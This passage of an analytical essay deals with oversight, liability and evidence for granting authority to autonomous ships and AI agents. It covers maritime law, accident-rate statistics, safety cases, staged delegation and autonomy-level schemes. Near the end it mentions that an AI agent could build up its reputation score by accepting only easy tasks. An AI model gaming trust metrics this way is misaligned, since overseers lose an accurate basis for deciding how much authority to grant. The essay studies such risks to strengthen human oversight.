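Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The press and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had identified the cause before the accidents became widely known. A master ashore is in a worse position because the alert about the sandbank was on the screen, a grounding makes news the same day, and the log will show that nobody opened the alert.

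Defenders of meaningful human control reply that naming the nearest person does not meet the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the condition is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, and only partly to find a culprit afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* instead describes the task as closing a *control gap*, which means building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, if the person held responsible lacked the authority, information, tools or time to intervene, responsibility was assigned by proximity instead of control. The organisation should then either move the responsibility to whoever has the controls or give the controls to the person it holds responsible.

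These replies rescue the theory, but they may not help the master, because journalists and prosecutors don't have to use a philosopher's definition. A dated record of who chose the number of ships and what average wait they expected would probably protect the master better.

### Duties and liability at sea

Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets out the duties of flag states (United Nations, 1982). A flag state must effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. It must also ensure that each ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers, and hold an inquiry into serious casualties on the high seas. The treaty greatly expanded earlier duties on safety and on the qualifications of masters and crews, according to FAO, the UN agency for food, agriculture and fisheries.

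Article 94 of UNCLOS does not expressly require the master to be on board. But a master in an office in another country is harder for the flag state to control, because its inspectors can't simply walk in. Under UNCLOS, only the flag state and the accused person's own country may prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship" after a collision or similar incident on the high seas. It is unclear whether that group includes a software engineer.

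Under SOLAS, neither the owner, the operating company nor any other person may prevent the master from taking a decision that the master considers necessary for safety of life at sea or protection of the environment. The International Safety Management Code, which governs how shipping companies manage safety, calls this the master's "overriding authority". The rule applies to people, including those who configure software, so a system that locked the master out could put its owner in breach. It gives a master ashore this authority but not the ability to use it, and a master who works for a separate remote operating company may have to resist the interests of two employers.

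The MASS Code does not allocate liability, as the law firm Hill Dickinson points out in Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*, so existing law has to decide who pays. The answer varies with the kind of damage:

| Damage | Who is likely to pay | Must the victim prove fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel oil on a beach | Shipowner, which the Bunkers Convention defines to include the manager and operator | No |
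| A fishing boat hit by the ship | Owner of the ship at fault | Usually yes |
| Loss caused by defective software | Supplier, under a contract or national law | Depends on the contract and country |

A remote operating company could well count as an "operator" of the ship under the Bunkers Convention, though its drafters almost certainly weren't thinking of such companies in 2001. If the convention applies, people with oil on their beach can get compensation even if the responsibility gap remains unresolved. The fishing crew, however, might have to pay for the damage to their own boat if nobody was at fault, because the 1910 convention on collisions leaves the losses from a purely accidental collision with those who suffer them.

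Compensation without proof of fault depends on sound insurance. At its April 2026 meeting, IMO's Legal Committee heard about a sunken ship whose insurance claims could not be effectively enforced, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) from LISCR, which runs Liberia's ship registry.

Cargo law may give an owner a reason to blame the master. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, which cover much of the world's sea cargo, a carrier does not have to pay for cargo damage that results from the master's negligence in navigation. It may have to pay if it failed to take due care to make the ship seaworthy before the voyage, and a court could decide that seaworthiness includes the software. After the grounding, the owner might save money by showing that the master should have opened the alert sooner.

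Friedman also suggests that a spill caused by an autonomous ship might not count as pollution under UNCLOS, which defines pollution as something that humans introduce into the sea. This worry is probably overstated, because the definition covers what people introduce "directly or indirectly", and people own the ship, load its fuel and send it to sea.

The Legal Committee has moved slowly on these questions. In April it adopted a revised road map for its work on autonomous ships, LISCR reports, but declined to plan a working group for its next session. It thought a working group would be premature until the Maritime Safety Committee had made more progress on the MASS Code, which that committee adopted in May. One view in the debate was that autonomous ships must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag state. The master's legal role was among the main unresolved issues in IMO's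 earlier review of its treaties, according to gCaptain.

### Does naming one master settle it?

The MASS Code makes one person responsible for the ship at all times, so a coastguard knows whom to call, the staff of a remote centre know whose order counts, and nobody can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem. However, it does not settle who is to blame if the responsible person had no chance to act.

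Van den Hoven's earlier work on pilots suggests a fair test. Before a flight, pilots should check whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty, or have others check for them. If they do neither and later cannot avoid a collision, they are responsible because they neglected the check. Designers must make such a check possible.

A master ashore makes the equivalent decision when taking command. If the master knew how long alerts would wait with four ships, and could refuse the fourth without losing the job, then the master made a real decision by accepting it and deserves some of the blame for the grounding. If the owner hid the waiting times or would have dismissed a master who refused, naming the master as responsible mostly just provides someone to blame.

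Other people who made decisions should be named as well. Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, argues in *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* for tracing each requirement of the MASS Code to the evidence that a ship meets it, and to whoever provides and accepts that evidence. For the grounded ship, such a record would name the manager who assigned four ships to one master, the engineer who left out the echo sounder and the official who accepted the risk assessment. If they had known beforehand that they would be named, one of them might have asked what the ship would do when nobody answered.

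## How much evidence justifies giving a system more authority?

An official who accepts a ship's risk assessment needs a standard to judge it by. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* sets the standard at the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship" and leaves the detailed criteria to the applicant and the flag administration. Conventional ships rarely have serious accidents, so a new system needs a very long record to show that it is as safe.

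### Three million hours

If accidents happen at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of sailing n hours without one is

e^(−r × n)

A ship with an accident rate of 3/n per hour has about a 5% chance of running for n hours without an accident. After n accident-free hours, an assessor can therefore rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours takes three million accident-free hours, or about 340 ship-years.

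About one distress call per million ship-hours is a realistic target. Container ships sent 85 distress calls per 10,000 vessels in 2023, according to Inmarsat's *The future of maritime safety report 2024* (2024), which works out to roughly that rate. Ship losses are rarer. Casual Navigation's *How Many Cargo Ships Sink Every Year?* puts them at 54 out of about 99,800 ships in 2021. A new system would need about 5,500 ship-years without a loss to show that it does no worse. The *Suzaku*'s 40-hour voyage rules out only rates above one accident every 13 hours.

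Even a good system may have an accident. If its true accident rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of running for three million hours without one. After one accident, it needs about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim.

Cars have the same problem. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence. A hundred ships could collect three million operating hours in under four years, but those hours could be counted together only if the ships' software and surroundings stayed the same.

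### When the count starts again

The 3/n rule assumes a constant accident rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that a new version of the software or a new environment can change the rate. Suppose 20 ships share the same software and the supplier updates it every three months. The fleet sails for about 44,000 hours on each version. Even with no accidents, that rules out only rates above one accident per 15,000 hours, or 20 months of sailing by one ship.

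*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (Arnaoot, 2025) proposes certifying autonomous ships in stages, first in simulation, then on a small rubber boat, then on crewed craft, and finally in a trial of 50,000 nautical miles. Developers who change the software after a failed simulation would have to rerun every case, because in Arnaoot's experience a fix for one case can break others. At 12 knots the final trial would last only about 4,200 hours, so completing it without a collision would rule out only rates above about six collisions a year.

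There is some reason to be more lenient when a simple, separate safety system prevents most accidents, because the ship's overall accident rate may then stay roughly constant while the learned software changes. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate as a possible first approximation, though an update can produce new kinds of error that the safety system doesn't catch.

A system's safety record can also keep part of its value when operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has worked through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter scenarios helps less and less. This reasoning depends on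 the new conditions probably being no harder and the car staying the same, so it would not apply to a ship that moves from a quiet fjord to a busy strait.

IMO calls for an additional survey after software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability, but doesn't specify how much of the earlier record still counts. A ship that changes flag, by contrast, loses its certificate even if its software and route stay the same.

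### What simulation and analysis add

Nobody puts software in charge of a ship knowing only how many hours it has sailed. Zhao and colleagues start from the assessor's confidence, before the trial, that the developers have met a strict safety goal. They then make the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief. For an accident-free trial of n hours, their result is approximately

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × e^((limit − goal) × n)

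where the odds compare the chance that the ship's accident rate is within the limit with the chance that it isn't. If the limit is one accident per million hours and the goal is one per ten million, the trial needed to reach 95% confidence is:

| Confidence before the trial | Accident-free ship-years needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 370 |
| 80% | 200 |
| 90% | 95 |
| 95% | 0 |

Raising the starting confidence from 80% to 90% saves about 100 ship-years, so an owner has a strong incentive to argue for the higher figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting confidence on how similar systems turned out after similar checks, but autonomous ships have few such precedents. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the starting confidence.

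Simulation can raise it, or destroy it quickly. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a search for movements of other ships that make a ship's collision-avoidance system fail. Because the search looks for trouble, the share of simulations that end in a collision is not an accident rate. An engineer can estimate one for each kind of encounter with

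accident rate = encounters per hour × chance of a collision in each

Suppose a ship meets a small boat hidden behind a larger vessel once every 500 hours, and the software hits the boat in 2 of 1,000 simulated runs. That makes four collisions per million hours from this kind of encounter alone, four times the limit. The estimate is reliable only if the simulator is realistic and the encounter rate is accurate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that the testing of driverless cars also needs a firmer statistical basis.

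A hazard analysis examines the ways a ship could come to harm. IMO asks that it consider both single failures and events that affect several systems at once, such as a storm that blocks the cameras' view and breaks the satellite link. The analysis can reveal a fault such as the ignored echo sounder, which the supplier can then fix, but it doesn't give an accident rate.

A *safety case* brings this evidence together in an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One for a ship's collision-avoidance software might include these claims:

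| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ship detects other vessels in time | Trials with boats of known size | A boat first detected too close to avoid |
| Software chooses safe turns | Replayed and simulated encounters | An unsafe turn in an ordinary encounter |
| Ship stays safe if nobody answers | Tests of each fallback state | An alert unanswered for longer than the tests lasted |

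Writing the last column before the ship sails makes a bad result harder to explain away. It also forces the owner to define terms. Zhang and colleagues point out that COLREG uses words such as "safe distance" without a standard numerical definition. Testing the second claim therefore requires choosing a distance first.

### Four stages and the way back

Software can build up part of its record before it has any authority. An owner might introduce collision-avoidance software in four stages, with conditions like these:

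| Stage | Before entering it | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software passes the simulated encounters | Officers judge its advice unsafe |
| Action with sign-off | 3,000 encounters without unsafe advice | An officer approves an unsafe turn |
| Action with a veto | Officers reject nearly all planted bad requests | A veto comes too late |
| Action within limits | Ship stays safe in tests when nobody responds | Ship crosses a limit without an alert |

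Ten ships with four encounters a day each would reach 3,000 encounters in 75 days. If none of the advice was unsafe, the 3/n rule puts the rate of unsafe advice below one encounter in 1,000. That may be good enough while an officer has to approve each turn, but on a ship with nobody watching, it could still mean an unsafe turn every 250 days. Because the officer is steering during the advice stage, the record doesn't show how the software handles the consequences of its own turns.

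Withdrawing authority from a system should take much less evidence than granting it more. If the true accident rate were one per million hours, a fleet would have only a 5% chance of an accident in its first 50,000 hours. One early accident is therefore a good reason to withdraw authority while investigators look for the cause, even though it proves little by itself. A fall in human takeovers is a poor reason to grant more authority, because officers may just be growing more trusting. Zhao and colleagues also reject extrapolating such trends to support safety claims.

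Commercial pressure makes it harder to reduce an AI system's authority. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. It recommends that teams keep a register of what they have delegated and why, and treats returning a task to people as a routine decision without stigma.

Someone must also be available to take back authority from a ship's software. If the owner has removed the crew, no one on the bridge can go back to approving the software's decisions, and an operator ashore may already be busy with other ships. The owner can still restrict the ship to quieter waters or lower speeds, or keep it in port. Keeping a crew available until the software has spent some time at the last stage would be sensible.

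### Provisional certificates and the second ship

IMO allows a limited grant of this kind. A flag administration may issue a provisional certificate before a ship's full-scale test, once the applicant has tested the individual systems and the administration has accepted any simulation results. The certificate covers a set period and area. During the trial, the ship should have extra protection, such as operating differently from the final design. For instance, a ship designed to sail without a crew might carry an officer who can take over.

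A six-month certificate gives one ship about 4,400 hours, about as many as Arnaoot's final trial. That is too few to show that the ship is as safe as a conventional one, but enough to test whether the radar, the software and the remote operations centre work together. The officer who is about to leave may also be the reason a trial has no collisions, so the owner should count every intervention and replay it in a simulator to find out what the software would have done alone.

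Approval can also become outdated without any change to the ship. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre that is approved to control one ship and then takes on a second, when it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval. If each ship sends two alerts an hour and each alert takes six minutes to handle, as in the earlier queueing example, the second ship increases the average wait from 45 seconds to two minutes. At 12 knots, the original ship then travels about 460 metres farther, on average, before anyone looks at its alert.

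"May be necessary" is too weak here. The centre should have to report its new waiting time to the administrations of all its ships before each new ship arrives.

### Should a person approve every consequential act?

The strictest view is that software should advise and a person should approve anything that matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make much of the case for this view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, though they don't go that far. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and cite a 1980 false alarm of more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, which people caught by comparing different warning systems. They oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints, and prefer systems that leave people some control. Their objection wouldn't apply to ordinary collision-avoidance software, but it might apply to a plant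 agent that wrote its own control programs.

Seafarers' organisations emphasise human command of the ship more than human approval of each action. *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026), from the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, highlights the master's overall responsibility for the ship, which a master can hold without approving every turn.

The best argument for approval is that a person may know something that nobody built into the software, as when an officer has heard on the radio that a tanker has lost its steering. The gas vessel's trip is a hard case for this view. Closing the inlet is consequential, since it can cost half a million pounds, but the vessel may rupture 70 seconds after the controller fails. Supporters can reasonably reply that an engineer approved the closure when setting the limit, but they then accept that approval can cover a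 whole class of future actions, which is how a certified envelope works.

### Authority within a certified envelope

The IMO and the classification societies favour granting authority function by function, under stated conditions. An inspector can then test each function within its limits, and an owner can withdraw authority for one function without taking the ship out of service. ABS, the classification society reviewing the empty-bridge plan for an ore carrier, also supported *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026), which covers bad weather and confined waters.

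A situation can meet every condition in the certificate and still be wrong for the software. Suppose a ship sails by itself in clear weather with no other traffic, and passes half a mile from three people clinging to an overturned dinghy. The radar shows a small floating object, and the software avoids it correctly. All the certificate's conditions hold, so nothing alerts a person. The designers could add a detector for people in the water, but only if they had thought of the case. Until then, a person could check the camera images periodically as a safeguard, which would take little effort.

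### Authority wherever the machine is safer

A third view is that software should have authority wherever it is shown to be safer than people. Transport regulators already use a milder rule, described by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, that a new system should be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Arnaoot expects autonomous ships to have far fewer accidents, because human error is the leading factor in most ship accidents.

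The best argument for this view is that waiting allows emergencies that software might prevent. At the container-ship rate, 1,000 ships send about 8.5 distress calls a year. If software halved that number, a ten-year delay would mean about 42 more emergencies. But RAND warns that a crash caused by immature technology could provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry, which would also delay the benefits.

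Software can reduce the average risk while increasing the risk to some people. Suppose crewed ships on a route have ten collisions with large ships and two with fishing boats, and software would have four with large ships and five with fishing boats over the same period. The total would fall from twelve to nine, but the fishing crews would be in more danger and gain nothing from the change. A regulator could require the software to be no worse for any group. That would be fairer, but each group would need its own record, and splitting 340 ship-years of evidence among the groups would leave less for each.

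The comparison should also include people and software working together. If a ship's officer using good software has fewer accidents than either alone, showing that the software is safer than the officer isn't enough to justify leaving the bridge unstaffed.

### Grading AI agents by the user's role

Recent schemes for office and web agents deal with the same choices. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does:

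1. As an operator, the user directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user deals only with obstacles and specified risky actions.
5. As an observer, the user can only watch or press an emergency off-switch.

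Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. They propose *autonomy certificates*, with which an outside body would set the highest level at which an agent may work with given tools in a given environment. If the tools or environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

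Feng and colleagues would find an agent's level of autonomy by testing it without help, then adding human involvement until it passes. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. This is hard to reconcile with their separation of autonomy from capability, because how much help an agent needs depends partly on its capability. The test is also poorly suited to physical equipment, because an agent could complete 99 tasks out of 100, clear a 95% pass mark and still wreck a pump in the remaining task.

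*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes basing permissions on the task as well as the agent. Agents could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In critical infrastructure, an agent would get access only when a task required it and only until the task ended, with human approval "where appropriate". Trusted agents would face fewer checks, and a sudden fall in an agent's reputation score would cancel its permissions automatically.

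Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could build up its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Similarly, a shipowner could build up a system's hours in mid-ocean, then apply to use it in a busy strait. Automatically cancelling a system's authority halfway through a turn could leave the ship lying across a traffic lane, so the ship needs a safe way to finish or hand over the manoeuvre first.

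### Which criteria can an owner measure?

Tomašev and colleagues include severity, reversibility and verifiability among their criteria. For ships and plants, the time available and the quality of the link matter too.

| Criterion | On a ship | In a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Time to closest approach | Process safety time for each fault |
| Quality of the link | Delay and dropouts | Delay and dropouts, if operators are off site |
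| Reversibility | Time and fuel to return to the route | Time to restore the old conditions |
| Severity | Ships and people nearby, cargo, fuel | Quantity of dangerous material, people nearby |
| Verifiability | Passing distance, within minutes | Product quality in hours, damage perhaps in months |

Time and link quality are the easiest to measure while the equipment is running, so a system can adjust its authority to them automatically. IMO already requires the remote centre's record to state the accepted performance of the link. An average can mislead, because a link that works 99.9% of the time is still down for nearly nine hours a year, and those hours may well coincide with storms. Nor can a system calculate the time to closest approach for a boat that the radar has missed.

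Engineers can test how long it takes to reverse an intended effect, such as a two-degree temperature rise in a reactor, but they can only estimate how long it would take to reverse an unintended one. They must also estimate severity in advance. Plant operators know how much gas their vessels hold, but a ship's radar doesn't show how many people are aboard a fishing boat.

How quickly an AI system can build a track record depends largely on how readily its decisions can be checked. A ship's operators can judge each turn to avoid another vessel as soon as that vessel has passed. Plant operators may get a month of good product after the software raises a setpoint, give it more authority on that basis, and discover a year later that the higher setpoint has corroded a pipe.
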